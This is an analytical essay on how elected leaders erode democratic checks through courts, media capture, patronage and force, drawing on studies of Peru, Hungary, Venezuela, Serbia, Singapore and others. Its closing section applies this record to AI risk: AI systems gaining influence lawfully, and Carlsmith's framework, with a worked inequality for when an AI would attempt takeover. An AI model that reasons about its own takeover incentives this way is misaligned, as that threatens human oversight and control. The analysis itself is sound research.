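Later studies disagree about whether correcting such beliefs about the other party reduces support for undemocratic practices. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) tested the treatments on 32,059 Americans. Several reduced this support, and the most effective included correcting beliefs about the other party and showing the danger of democratic collapse. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite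 conclusion about corrections.

It is also unclear whether a correction that changes some people's answers in an experiment would still affect their votes months later. Participants typically answer minutes after reading the correction, while real voters may hear the opposite from politicians and television for months before an election.

### Giving up checks to end deadlock

Some voters may want to weaken checks and balances because they see them as an obstacle. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2023) tested this in a laboratory. Participants chose between two ways for an executive and a legislature to settle on a policy. Under checks and balances, a reform needed the agreement of both. Under special powers, the executive always got its way, but participants paid a cost that represented corruption.

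Participants didn't know whether the reform would benefit them, only how likely it was to do so. They did know whether each branch always wanted reform, always opposed it, or honestly proposed whatever was best. Suppose the executive always wants reform and the legislature always blocks it. Special powers are then worth having if

a × (2q − 1) > r

where q is the probability that the reform is beneficial, a is the loss from choosing the wrong policy, and r is the cost of corruption. If a is 10 and r is 2, for example, participants should give up the checks only when q is above 60 percent.

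Each participant made this choice in 14 scenarios. In most treatments the instructions avoided political language and described only two decision-makers and two rules. As Forteza and colleagues expected, participants granted special powers more often when a deadlock blocked a reform that was likely to help them. But they also did so more often when the blocked reform was likely to harm them, and even when the legislature blocking it was known to be honest, which meant the reform was certainly bad. In that case, with the numbers above, participants who granted special powers would lose 12 and gain nothing.

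Participants' mistakes, their attitudes to risk and their politics did not explain the result, although these tests may have been too small to detect an effect. The experimenters also asked in every scenario whether there was a deadlock, which may have made participants want to end it. Forteza and colleagues reply that real presidents complain about obstruction much more forcefully. When Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992, he blamed it for blocking reform, and 71 percent of poll respondents approved.

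The laboratory result may help explain why leaders with opposite economic programmes have won support for weakening the same institutions, since frustration with deadlock can help either kind of leader. The bribery model by Acemoglu and his coauthors fits Chávez better than it fits a president whose reforms the rich supported.

An experiment in Öztürk (2026) also suggests that voters care less about checks on the executive than about elections. More than 35,000 people in 32 countries compared invented countries with different institutions and levels of prosperity and physical security. They consistently prioritized free and fair elections but cared less about limits on the executive, especially when the alternative was prosperity. A leader who attacks the courts first and elections later therefore starts where he can expect less public resistance.

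### Real campaigns and the defeats in Poland and Hungary

Respondents in these experiments get a short, accurate description of what a politician did. Real voters may hear about a change to the courts from a station that supports the government, along with an argument that the judges were corrupt, and many never hear about it. This should make the experiments overstate how much voters punish undemocratic leaders, as the Istanbul comparison suggests. The experiments may also understate punishment, because most leave out the anger that builds over years and the opponents who organize around that anger.

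Experiments separate voters' views on democracy from their views on prices, corruption and public services, but in an election voters judge all of these together. Poland and Hungary show how hard it is to separate these views using election results. PiS's vote share rose by six points between 2015 and 2019, and Fidesz's by nine between 2014 and 2022, although each party had captured its country's constitutional court by the later election. If many of their voters objected to the capture, other considerations outweighed that objection.

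Other grievances had grown by the time the two parties lost. Polish inflation passed 18 percent in early 2023, and Borbáth describes Hungarians' complaints about corruption and failing services. But ordinary grievances could also stem from the damage to democracy. In 2020 Poland's Tribunal, which PiS had captured, imposed a near-total ban on abortion, which set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism. A Polish voter who told a pollster that she cared most about abortion would count as voting on policy, even though the policy came from that court. A Hungarian who complained about corruption may likewise have been objecting to prosecutors who left the government's friends alone.

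Surveys that ask voters for their main reason can't separate these motives. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians?* (2026), a review of the research, tries to explain why leaders in Western democracies can repeatedly break democratic rules without losing votes. Poland and Hungary suggest that such leaders can eventually lose support, but it's unclear from these cases how much of the loss was punishment for breaking the rules.

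## Measured effects of capturing media, money and jobs

Leaders can influence an election without changing any law by paying television owners, sending state advertising to friendly newspapers, or taking jobs away from opponents. The effects are hard to measure because governments tend to support media that already like them, and because their opponents often differ from their supporters in income and education. Researchers have dealt with these problems by using bribe receipts, a government's own list of its opponents, sudden changes of media owner, and maps of radio reception.

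*The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) traces the word "capture" to regulatory economics, where it describes agencies that come to serve the industries they are supposed to regulate. Applied to the media, the term shifts attention from censorship laws and state ownership to subtler kinds of pressure.

### What judges, politicians and television owners cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records and later testimony to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to win Fujimori a third term.

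| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–10,000 | $250,000 (a rough guess) |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Three largest private television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

In return for $500,000 a month, Channel 2 agreed to let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. McMillan and Zoido infer from the prices he paid that television was the strongest check on the government.

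They think television cost so much partly because Montesinos needed all the popular channels but only some of the politicians. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. With 69 opposition members to choose from, Montesinos could turn down anyone who asked for too much. But a single independent channel could broadcast what all the others were hiding, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

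Television also helps with the coordination problem in Weingast's model. Someone who sees a bribe on the evening news knows that millions of others have seen it too. In September 2000 the one channel Montesinos had not bribed, a small cable station, showed a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Other channels then showed it too, and the government soon collapsed. But economic growth had already slowed, and a rigged election had already set off protests. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, stayed in office after the release of similarly damaging tapes that year.

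The weakness in the inference is that the size of a bribe depends on how hard the recipient is to buy as well as on how much their cooperation is worth. Television owners were much richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them. The low bribes paid to judges therefore don't show that courts mattered little. Baruch Ivcher, Channel 2's majority owner, said he had refused a bribe of $19 million. In 1997, after the channel investigated Montesinos, the government took away Ivcher's citizenship, which he needed to own a channel, and a compliant judge handed control to minority shareholders. These measures silenced Ivcher, which by his account the bribe offer had failed to do, but they also brought protests and condemnation abroad. The bribe records, which are incomplete, list $11,000 in payments to two judges connected with the case.

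These prices also come from a country where force had already weakened the checks on the president. Fujimori gained control over the judges after his self-coup of 1992, and by 1997 the government could dismiss 73 percent of them because their posts were provisional. Judges with secure jobs would probably have cost more. The prices therefore show what it cost to control institutions after a self-coup, not what a leader could achieve by purely legal means.

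### State advertising in Hungary

A government can also pay media owners through advertising, which looks like ordinary business. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares where Hungary's state-owned and private firms advertised between 1994 and 2016. Both kinds of firm want to reach customers, so if only the state-owned firms shift their advertising when an outlet changes owners, the audience is unlikely to be the reason.

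Until 2015, most of Hungary's right-wing media belonged to the business group of Lajos Simicska, Viktor Orbán's former college roommate. The two men fell out that February, and other investors with ties to the government then built up or bought new outlets.

| Event | Change in state firms' advertising |
|---|---|
| Orbán returns to power in 2010, a year after Simicska's group bought billboard companies | Share of billboard spending on them rises from 30% to over 80% |
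| Simicska's business partner buys the free newspaper Metropol (2011) | Its share of print spending rises from 20% to 50% in one month |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out (2015) | Share of print spending in Simicska's two dailies falls from 60% to 20% |
| Investors close to the central bank's governor buy the news site Origo (2016) | Its share, compared with its main rival, rises by 49 to 61 points more than among private firms |

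Private firms showed no similar shifts. News coverage also changed along with the state firms' money. Szeidl and Szucs searched the outlets' online articles for known corruption scandals. After Origo's sale, the share of its articles covering these scandals fell by 1.65 percentage points relative to its main rival, Index. After the quarrel, the share in Simicska's main daily, Magyar Nemzet, rose by 1.25 points relative to a right-wing paper he didn't own. These changes are large because scandals usually appeared in only a few percent of articles. Before the quarrel, Magyar Nemzet had covered corruption much less than the main left-wing daily; afterward, the gap almost disappeared.

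The billboards have no news coverage for the government to reward, so they are evidence against the objection that the owners may have agreed with Orbán and would have protected him without being paid. In the published version, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) find that owners' beliefs and advertising both influenced coverage. They also find that advertising can affect who owns the media, because it makes owning an outlet more profitable for the government's friends.

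The comparison with private firms may also understate the political effect on advertising, because some of those firms may have followed the government's wishes. Atlatszo's *This is how politics distorts the advertising market in Hungary* describes research on political pressure that diverts private companies' advertising.

*Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals* (2011) studied four Argentine newspapers from 1998 to 2007. In months when government advertising was one standard deviation higher, a newspaper gave 0.23 of a front page less to government corruption. The same pattern could arise without any favours, because a big scandal might sell more papers and attract private advertisers, leaving less room for government advertisements. That explanation is much less likely when advertising changes suddenly, within a month of an outlet being sold.

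### What a new owner changes

Two papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how new owners affect news coverage. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* compares outlets that a company bought with outlets whose sale fell through. Once bought, outlets that began as television stations closed 74 percent of the gap between their coverage and the buyer's within six months, and newspapers closed 83 percent within a year. When a deal failed, the gap did not close.

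*Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) examined 39 changes of newspaper ownership and found no shift in political slant towards that of the new owner's other outlets. Both results could be right, because a newspaper can cover the same subjects as its sister outlets without adopting their politics. In the 2026 study, an owner's preferred slant can only be estimated from the owner's other outlets, and 39 cases may be too few to detect a modest change.

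The state was rewarding friendly outlets, which gave Origo's new owners a reason to change its politics that an ordinary buyer lacks. The Hungarian results are therefore better evidence about ownership combined with government money than about ownership alone.

### Radio before and after Hitler's appointment

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) measures effects on votes, which the Peruvian and Hungarian studies do not, and compares the effects of radio under different governments. German radio stations avoided politics until 1929. The Weimar governments then used radio to defend their policies and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he spoke on the radio 16 times in five weeks.

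Radio signals were much stronger in some places than in others. Adena and colleagues calculated signal strength in 958 districts from the terrain and the location and power of the transmitters, then compared changes in the Nazi vote. They estimate that without radio, the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote instead of 18.2 percent in September 1930, but only 41.0 percent instead of 43.9 percent in March 1933.

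Hitler's coalition won only 51.9 percent of the vote in March 1933. Without the 2.9 points attributed to radio, it would have had about 49 percent, unless the lost Nazi votes had gone to its partner, the DNVP. Hitler might therefore have missed even an ordinary majority. The Enabling Act would probably still have passed, because it had 85 votes to spare and 2.9 percent of the seats is about 19.

Areas with good reception tended to be more urban and richer, so they might have voted differently anyway. Adena and colleagues address this by comparing each district with itself over time and by checking that radio had no apparent effect on outcomes from before it carried political news. These checks help less for February 1933, when the government was also arresting Communists and attacking Social Democratic meetings. If this violence was more effective in places that happened to have good reception,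 the estimated effect of radio would include some of the effect of the violence.

The effect of broadcasts also depended on the audience. Under the dictatorship, anti-Semitic broadcasts increased deportations and hostile letters to a Nazi newspaper in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, but reduced them where anti-Semitism had historically been weak. Control of broadcasting may therefore do more to mobilize people who are already sympathetic than to convert opponents.

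### The list of Chávez's opponents

In Venezuela, the pressure fell on individual voters. Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing Hugo Chávez. A billboard in Caracas warned, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." After Chávez won the recall referendum in August 2004, a computer program called Maisanta spread through government offices. Anyone who typed in a voter's identity number could see whether that person had signed the third petition.

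*The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2009) matched the lists to official household surveys from 1997 to 2006 by birth date, sex and neighbourhood, for a sample of 145,937 people. Relative to non-signers, signers lost about 5 percent of their earnings in 2005–06 and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The published article, Hsieh and colleagues (2011), puts the fall in employment at 1.3 points. Signers also became less likely to work in the public sector and more likely to work informally.

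The main objection is that signers already differed from other voters. They were better educated and earned almost 10 percent more, so a change in the economy could have hurt them more. Hsieh and colleagues point out that the pay gap was stable until 2004. People who hadn't signed but worked in the same kinds of jobs or industries had no clear loss of earnings.

The best evidence for retaliation comes from differences between the petitions. People who had signed the third petition, the only one in the program, lost about 9 percent of their earnings, while those who had signed only the first or second had no measurable loss. But signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 percent in 2003–04, before the program circulated widely. Employers could have found their names on a pro-government legislator's website by then, but this group may also have been falling behind already for other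 reasons.

Some signers may also have left government jobs by choice. In a 2008 survey, 24 percent of the people who said they had changed jobs because of a layoff blamed their political opinions. That supports retaliation as an explanation, although it relies on respondents' beliefs about their employers' motives. The study measures what people lost by opposing Chávez, but not how many later kept quiet or voted for him because they had seen what happened to the signers.

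### Jobs and loans in Hungarian villages

A secret ballot should protect voters from this kind of punishment, because officials have no record of how each person voted. But someone whose income depends on the mayor may still not want to take the risk. After Hungary's 2014 election, the political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young surveyed 1,860 people in 93 villages. Many poor villagers depended on workfare, a programme of public jobs for the unemployed, and mayors influenced who got a place.

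People may be afraid to admit that someone threatened them, so Mares and Young used list experiments. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as one saying that the mayor threatened to withhold work. People say how many statements are true, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.6, about 10 percent of people in the second group must have counted the sensitive statement.

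ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary* lists the four practices they documented:

- buying votes
- offering public benefits in return for votes
- threatening to take benefits away
- threats from private individuals, such as employers and moneylenders

Favours and threats are closely connected, because a voter who has received a workfare job has something to lose at the next election.

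List experiments protect respondents but give less precise estimates. If 1,860 people split evenly between the two groups and their answers typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, which makes it hard to measure how common a fairly rare threat is. The villages also came from only three counties. A survey taken after an election can show that the pressure existed, but not how people would have voted without it. That pressure helps explain why crowded opposition rallies mattered in such villages in 2026.

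### How much of this pressure was lawful

The studies give good evidence that these tools affected prices, news coverage and earnings, but only the German one estimates their effect on votes.

| Tool | Effect on votes measured? | Force in the background | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes in Peru | No | Self-coup six years before the records begin | Criminal |
| State advertising in Hungary | No | None | Mostly lawful in form |
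| Radio in Germany | Yes | Arrests and terror during the 1933 campaign | Government control lawful, campaign partly not |
| Petition list in Venezuela | No | Failed coup by opponents in 2002 | Unlawful, mostly unpunished |
| Pressure on Hungarian villagers | No | None needed | Threats unlawful but hard to prove |

State advertising in Hungary is the clearest case of pressure without violence or an obvious crime. Szeidl and Szucs estimate that favouritism wasted between 9 and 33 percent of state firms' advertising spending. An auditor could call that misuse of public funds, but each purchase on its own looks like a normal business decision.

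German radio was just as easy to take over, because Franz von Papen's government had put it under firm state control in 1932. Hitler gained control of it when he became chancellor.

Job retaliation is less lawful, though it can look routine. In 2018 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Venezuela had ended three women's government contracts because they signed the recall petition. Officials had relied on an ordinary termination clause. A Hungarian mayor who leaves someone off a workfare list could likewise claim there were too few places.

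Lawful or deniable pressure can therefore change what people read and what they lose by opposing the government. None of these studies shows that such pressure decided an election without force. Only one estimate exists of how many votes such a tool won for a government that was dismantling democracy, and it is for March 1933, when that government was also arresting its opponents.

Captured courts are harder to study this way, because a country usually has only one constitutional court and researchers have nothing similar to compare it with. Ivcher's case suggests that a captured court may help a ruler mainly by making other tools work. McMillan and Zoido argue more generally that controlling both judges and television is worth more to a ruler than the two are worth separately. If so, studies that measure one tool at a time will miss part of what a leader gains by controlling several.

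## Whether any legal route succeeded without force

Lawful pressure can keep critics off the air and make opposition harder, but a ruler also needs to stay in power when that pressure stops working. Whether anyone has done this without force depends on what counts as using force. Some rulers use it at the start, before they control the courts, to remove rivals. Some hold it in reserve, and people obey because they expect arrest or worse if they don't. Others turn to it only when they would otherwise lose. Laebens's definition of aggrandizement still includes leaders who become violent late.

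Force held in reserve is hard to observe, because a ruler whose threats work never has to carry them out. A country where people like the government and one where they fear it may have equally few political prisoners. The size of the police does little to distinguish them either, since every state has police.

The best evidence comes from the moments when opponents first had a real chance to win an election or block the ruler's plans. If the ruler attacked these opponents, fear probably contributed to the earlier calm. If he gave way, he either had no usable force or chose not to use it, and it is often impossible to tell which.

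### Venezuela

Hugo Chávez took office in 1999 after winning an election. The constitution had no procedure for calling a constituent assembly, but the Supreme Court, whose judges he had not chosen, let him hold a referendum on calling one. His supporters won more than 90 percent of the seats. In August 1999 the assembly declared a judicial emergency, and a commission it set up removed hundreds of judges. Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* notes that people across the political spectrum wanted the judiciary overhauled. In a 1998 survey, only 0.8 percent of Venezuelans had confidence in it.

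The new constitution required a two-thirds vote of the legislature to impeach a Supreme Court judge. By early 2004 the court was evenly split between Chávez's allies and opponents. That March the electoral council rejected 876,017 of the 2.7 million signatures for a referendum on recalling him. The court's electoral chamber restored them, and a week later its constitutional chamber, where his allies had a majority, overruled that decision.

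In May Chávez signed the law that enlarged the court to 32 judges. Legislators could now elect a judge by a simple majority if three earlier votes had failed to produce two-thirds. They could also get around the impeachment rule by voting, again by a simple majority, to "nullify" a judge's appointment, for example because his "public attitude" had harmed the court's prestige. The constitutional chamber let them remove one judge this way. By the end of the year the government had filled 15 of the 32 seats without using soldiers.

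Chávez survived a recall referendum in 2004. In 2007, voters narrowly rejected his constitutional reform, and he accepted the result, which did not remove him from office. In another referendum in 2009, voters approved the change he wanted most, an end to term limits.

His successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost a more important vote. In December 2015, during an economic collapse, the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Human rights violations and abuses in the context of protests* (2017) describes what followed. The outgoing legislature named 13 new Supreme Court judges. In January 2016 the court cited irregularities in one state, declared the new legislature in contempt and ruled all its decisions invalid. The electoral council then postponed a recall referendum against Maduro indefinitely.

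For more than a year, Venezuela's captured court had cancelled most of the effect of the government's election defeat. But when the court claimed the legislature's powers in March 2017, mass protests began, and the government used force against them. By the end of July, prosecutors were investigating 124 deaths. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) attributed at least 46 to the security forces and 27 to armed government supporters, while protesters or other opponents had allegedly killed at least four people. Venezuelan organizations counted 5,051 arbitrary detentions, and more than 600 civilians were brought before military courts. The government did not let OHCHR's investigators into the country, so they relied on documents and 135 interviews. Human Rights Watch reached broadly similar findings.

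Before Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the authorities barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado from running, so Edmundo González ran in her place. The government claimed that Maduro won 51.95 percent of the vote, and *Hace tres meses el pueblo ratificó la construcción de su propia historia*, in the state newspaper Correo del Orinoco, repeats that figure. The government never published the results by polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which gave González about two-thirds of the vote. About two dozen people died in the protests that followed, and the authorities arrested about 2,000. González went into exile in Spain.

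US forces removed Maduro by capturing him on 3 January 2026, and two days later the Supreme Court ordered his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, according to Caracol Radio's *¿Qué se sabe de las elecciones presidenciales en Venezuela?* (2026). According to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026), Washington wants Venezuela to renew the court by the end of the year and the electoral council soon after. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. She has been negotiating with part of the opposition since August, but Machado rejects the plan to hold regional elections first, as MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports.

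In October Rodríguez announced that she had told the security forces to detain nobody without a court order unless they caught the person committing a crime (Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela* (2026)). This instruction suggests that they had not been obeying the law. Venezuelans tried to vote Maduro's government out in 2015 and 2024, and Rodríguez, his former vice-president, still governs. His capture therefore doesn't show that they could have removed his government by voting.

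### Nicaragua, El Salvador and Benin

Daniel Ortega returned to Nicaragua's presidency in 2007 after winning an election. Friendly judges ruled in 2009 that the ban on consecutive terms didn't apply to him, and in 2014 his party removed it from the constitution. He relied mostly on law and patronage until April 2018, when a cut to pensions set off protests and protesters soon demanded that he resign. Ortega cancelled the cut within days, but the protests continued, and police and armed supporters crushed them. More than 300 people died, most of them protesters or bystanders. Nord and colleagues place Nicaragua and Venezuela among the countries with the lowest scores for liberal democracy in 2025.

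In February 2020, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador entered the legislature with armed soldiers to press deputies to approve a security loan. A year later his party won a two-thirds majority, and on its first day in session the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber. The judges ruled that evening that their removal was unconstitutional, but police escorted their replacements into the court. The new judges then let Bukele run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had been understood to forbid.

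In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in three days, El Salvador's legislature declared a state of exception that suspended several rights of people under arrest. It has renewed the measure every month, and police and soldiers have detained more than 80,000 people. The murder rate fell steeply, and Bukele won about 85 percent of the vote in 2024. In July 2025 deputies voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election. They could do this in one evening because an amendment in January had removed the requirement for two successive legislatures to approve constitutional changes.

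Bukele's government is a poor example of rule without force. His popularity seems genuine, but it rests partly on a mass detention campaign that he could easily turn against political opponents. Those opponents have not yet had a real chance to win, so nobody knows what he would do if they did.

Patrice Talon of Benin at first accepted defeat when his constitutional reform fell three votes short in parliament in 2017. But before the 2019 legislative election, new rules on party registration and high deposits kept every opposition party off the ballot. Soldiers fired on protesters, and several people died. The exclusion also helped Talon at the next presidential election, because candidates now needed sponsors among deputies and mayors, and his opponents had almost none. In 2021 a special court sentenced one would-be challenger, Reckya Madougou, to 20 years in prison for financing terrorism.

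Until he left office in 2026, Talon relied more on registration rules than on soldiers, but soldiers were present at protests against those rules. In December 2025, his government also needed help from Nigeria's air force to defeat a mutiny by some of its own soldiers.

### Serbia

Aleksandar Vučić's party had governed Serbia since 2012. In November 2024 a concrete canopy collapsed at the railway station in Novi Sad and killed 16 people. Students blamed corruption in the station's renovation and blockaded their universities. The prime minister resigned in January 2025, but the protests continued, and the students eventually drew up a list of candidates, none of them students. Cotidianul's *Sfârșitul erei Vucic în Serbia* (2026) describes them choosing 250 people from outside party politics, such as doctors, teachers and artists.

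Vučić resigned as president in September 2026 to lead his party in an early parliamentary election on 25 October. The campaign was far from peaceful or fair. Los Angeles Times' *Serbia’s long-serving leader Vucic concedes defeat in seismic political shift* (2026) mentions detentions, cyberattacks on activists and almost complete government control of the media. RMF24's *Obóz rządzący przegrywa wybory w Serbii, „Lista Studencka” triumfuje* reports that police and gendarmes took up positions around the election commission, the president's offices and the public broadcaster before the polls closed.

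Vučić conceded about an hour and a half after voting ended. Fakti.bg's *Student List Wins 140 Seats in Serbia’s Parliament* gives the students' list 53 percent of the vote and 140 of the 250 seats. Vučić's coalition won 103 seats with about 39 percent. East Journal's *SERBIA* (2026) credits the size of the defeat and the speed of the concession with preventing clashes, and reports that hooded men quickly left a camp of his supporters outside parliament after he spoke.

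Vučić had force available on election night and did not use it to stay in power. He may never have intended to, or a 14-point defeat may have made it hopeless. The police may also have been there to prevent violence by either side. He blamed foreign governments and later accused his opponents of "revolutionary terror", but Xinhua's *Serbia's new parliament formally constituted* (2026) reports that in November he promised his deputies would not obstruct the new parliament. The students' list had not formed a government by late November, and Serbia elects a new president on 27 December.

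Voters have since defeated two of the leaders whom Laebens coded as takeovers, Orbán and Vučić. That leaves four takeovers among the 25 concluded cases on her list, or 16 percent.

### Singapore

Singapore is the strongest candidate for lasting control with little violence. The People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959, longer than any other party discussed here, and has killed very few opponents. However, Singapore was not a case of executive aggrandizement in Laebens's sense, because it was still a self-governing British colony when the PAP took office.

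The PAP's first serious rival was the Barisan Sosialis (Socialist Front), which 13 PAP legislators helped found after leaving the party in 1961. It had strong support in the trade unions. Their departure left the PAP with 26 of 51 seats. In February 1963 police detained more than 100 people without trial, including many Barisan leaders. A security council on which the British and Malayan governments also sat had approved the operation. In the election seven months later, the PAP won 37 seats with 47 percent of the vote, against 13 seats and 33 percent for the Barisan.

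The government called the detainees part of a communist conspiracy, and historians still dispute the extent of any conspiracy. It is also unclear whether the Barisan would have won with its leaders free. But the Barisan's best chance of winning came in 1963, and the PAP's leader, Lee Kuan Yew, responded with mass arrests. The Barisan boycotted the next election, in 1968, and the PAP held every seat from then until 1981.

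In later decades, PAP leaders relied more on civil courts, suing opponents for defamation and winning large damages. An opponent who can't pay goes bankrupt, which bars them from sitting in parliament. J. B. Jeyaretnam, who ended the PAP's monopoly in 1981, lost his seat this way in 2001. PAP leaders say they were defending their reputations against false accusations of dishonesty.

The government could still detain people without trial, and in 1987 it detained 22 over an alleged Marxist plot. The Court of Appeal ruled the next year that judges could examine the grounds for such detentions. Within weeks, the PAP protected its power to use force by lawfully amending the constitution and the security law in parliament to prevent such review.

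The PAP won 66 percent of the vote in 2025. Decades of growth and good public housing have given people reasons other than fear to vote for it. No one can say how much of its long rule is due to these benefits, the lawsuits or the early arrests. It has never lost a national election, so whether it would leave office after a defeat is untested.

### Manipulation instead of terror

Lee is a model for the kind of ruler described in *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019). The paper argues that many modern autocrats survive by persuading the public that they are competent. An educated elite can see a bad ruler's failures, so he bribes or censors its members to keep them from telling everyone else. Visible violence would damage his image. Lee once reproached Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, for arresting a rival under a security law instead of for an ordinary crime.

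Their evidence covers leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They gathered estimates of political killings and prisoners from more than 950 sources, up to 2015.

| Measure | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
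| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Accused of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |
| First took office through an election | 14% (1970s) | 56% |

The decline in violence is probably real. Because recent leaders might look milder only for having had less time in power, Guriev and Treisman looked separately at leaders who had left office within ten years and faced no civil war. The share with more than ten killings a year still fell, from 61 percent for the 1970s group to 17 percent for the 2000s group. More thorough reporting in recent decades should also have made newer leaders look more violent.

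These rulers may still need force when their popularity falls, and some may look like manipulators only because they haven't yet faced a crisis. Guriev and Treisman concede that such states can revert to overt dictatorship, and give Turkey after 2016 as a possible example. Their data end before the worst repression in Venezuela and Nicaragua. If Nicaragua's state was responsible for 250 of the deaths in 2018, for instance, those killings alone would average about 13 a year over Ortega's time in office since 2007, enough to put him in the more violent group.

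*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) allows for force. Citizens who conclude that a ruler is incompetent overthrow him, and he can equip the police to stop them as well as pay for propaganda and censorship. In their earlier model, in *How Modern Dictators Survive*, incompetent rulers survive as long as economic shocks are not too large. Nord and colleagues report that torture was getting substantially worse in 33 countries in 2025, which suggests that the long decline may have stopped or reversed.

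But Orbán and Vučić also became unpopular, and neither turned to mass violence, perhaps partly because they had less to fear from losing office. In Guriev and Treisman's data, 17 percent of rulers who had held no political prisoners suffered exile, prison or death within a year of leaving office, compared with 46 percent of those who had. Guriev and Treisman make no causal claim, and violent rulers may differ in other ways. Still, a ruler who has already had protesters shot has more reason to do it again than to concede.

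### Dominance without security

The table below compares how nine rulers or ruling parties came to power and what they did at the main test. It leaves out force held in reserve because evidence of it is rare.

| Country | Force at the start | Main test | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Arrests and street terror | Enabling Act vote, 1933 | Kept opposing deputies out; armed men in the chamber |
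| Turkey | None by the AKP | Lost majority, June 2015 | Repeat election amid renewed fighting; later jailed rivals |
| Hungary | None | 2026 election | Conceded |
| Venezuela | None in 1999 | Lost legislature, 2015 | Court voided its acts; deadly repression in 2017 |
| Nicaragua | None in 2007 | Protests, 2018 | Deadly repression; later jailed rivals |
| El Salvador | Soldiers in parliament, police at the court | None yet | – |
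| Serbia | None | 2026 election | Deployed police, then conceded |
| Benin | None in 2016 | 2019 election | Barred opposition parties; soldiers shot at protesters |
| Singapore | None in 1959 | 1963 election | Detained opposition leaders beforehand |

A ruler can become dominant by legal means. Orbán and Vučić controlled most of the media and won repeatedly for well over a decade, with far less violence than Maduro or Ortega used. The cases also give some support to the claim that law alone doesn't protect a ruler from removal. Both men left when they lost by about 14 points, and every ruler in the table who kept power through a serious challenge used arrests or killings at some stage.

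Venezuela and Turkey complicate the claim that legal routes to autocracy need force to succeed. The court Maduro controlled neutralized the legislature for more than a year before the worst violence, and Erdoğan's repeat election in 2015 was constitutional. A captured court or a second vote can therefore undo an electoral defeat for a time. Both governments later used force or prison against opponents who kept challenging them, but a less persistent opposition might have given up before then.

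A bigger difficulty is that this test can show only that a ruler was insecure. A ruler whom the law had made completely secure would never face an opponent with a real chance, so he would count as untested, not as a success. Singapore since the late 1960s might be such a case, though mass detention helped make its rulers secure. Only two of the nine, Hungary and Serbia, had a ruler who lost and didn't fight to stay, and both defeats came in the same region and the same year. In either country, the ruler might have fought to stay if the defeat had been narrow. El Salvador's next presidential election is due in 2027, but it will be a test only if Bukele becomes much less popular before then.

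## What the record implies for gradual AI influence

Writers on AI risk make three different claims about a slow, mostly lawful loss of control, and they sometimes cite the same dictators for all of them:

- AI systems with goals of their own might gain wealth and influence lawfully because seizing power by force would cost them more.
- An elected leader might use obedient AI systems to remove the checks on his power.
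- People might lose influence without anyone planning it, as AI takes over work that states and companies now need people to do.

The record of human leaders is most relevant to the claim about an elected leader, because such a leader would start with the same office and face the same courts. It applies only by analogy to AI systems that act for themselves or to an unplanned loss of influence.

### Would an AI system prefer to obey the law?

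In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a framework for when an AI system would try to take over the world. The system must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about results far enough in the future that a takeover could help bring them about. Its incentives must also favour the attempt, which depends on what it could get by cooperating, how much more it would gain from control, how strongly it objects to steps such as lying or killing, its chance of success, and how bad failure would be.

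These incentives can be written as a simple condition. An attempt is worthwhile if

p × T − (1 − p) × F − I > B

where p is the chance of success, T is the value of control, F is the loss from failing, I is the weight of the system's objections, and B is what it gets by cooperating. Suppose T is 100, F is 50, I is 10 and B is 60. The system should then try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If cooperation brought it only 10, a 47 percent chance would be enough. Carlsmith's complaint about the classic arguments for AI risk is that they assume p is close to 1 by many different routes, in which case the other terms hardly matter. For a weaker system they matter a great deal.

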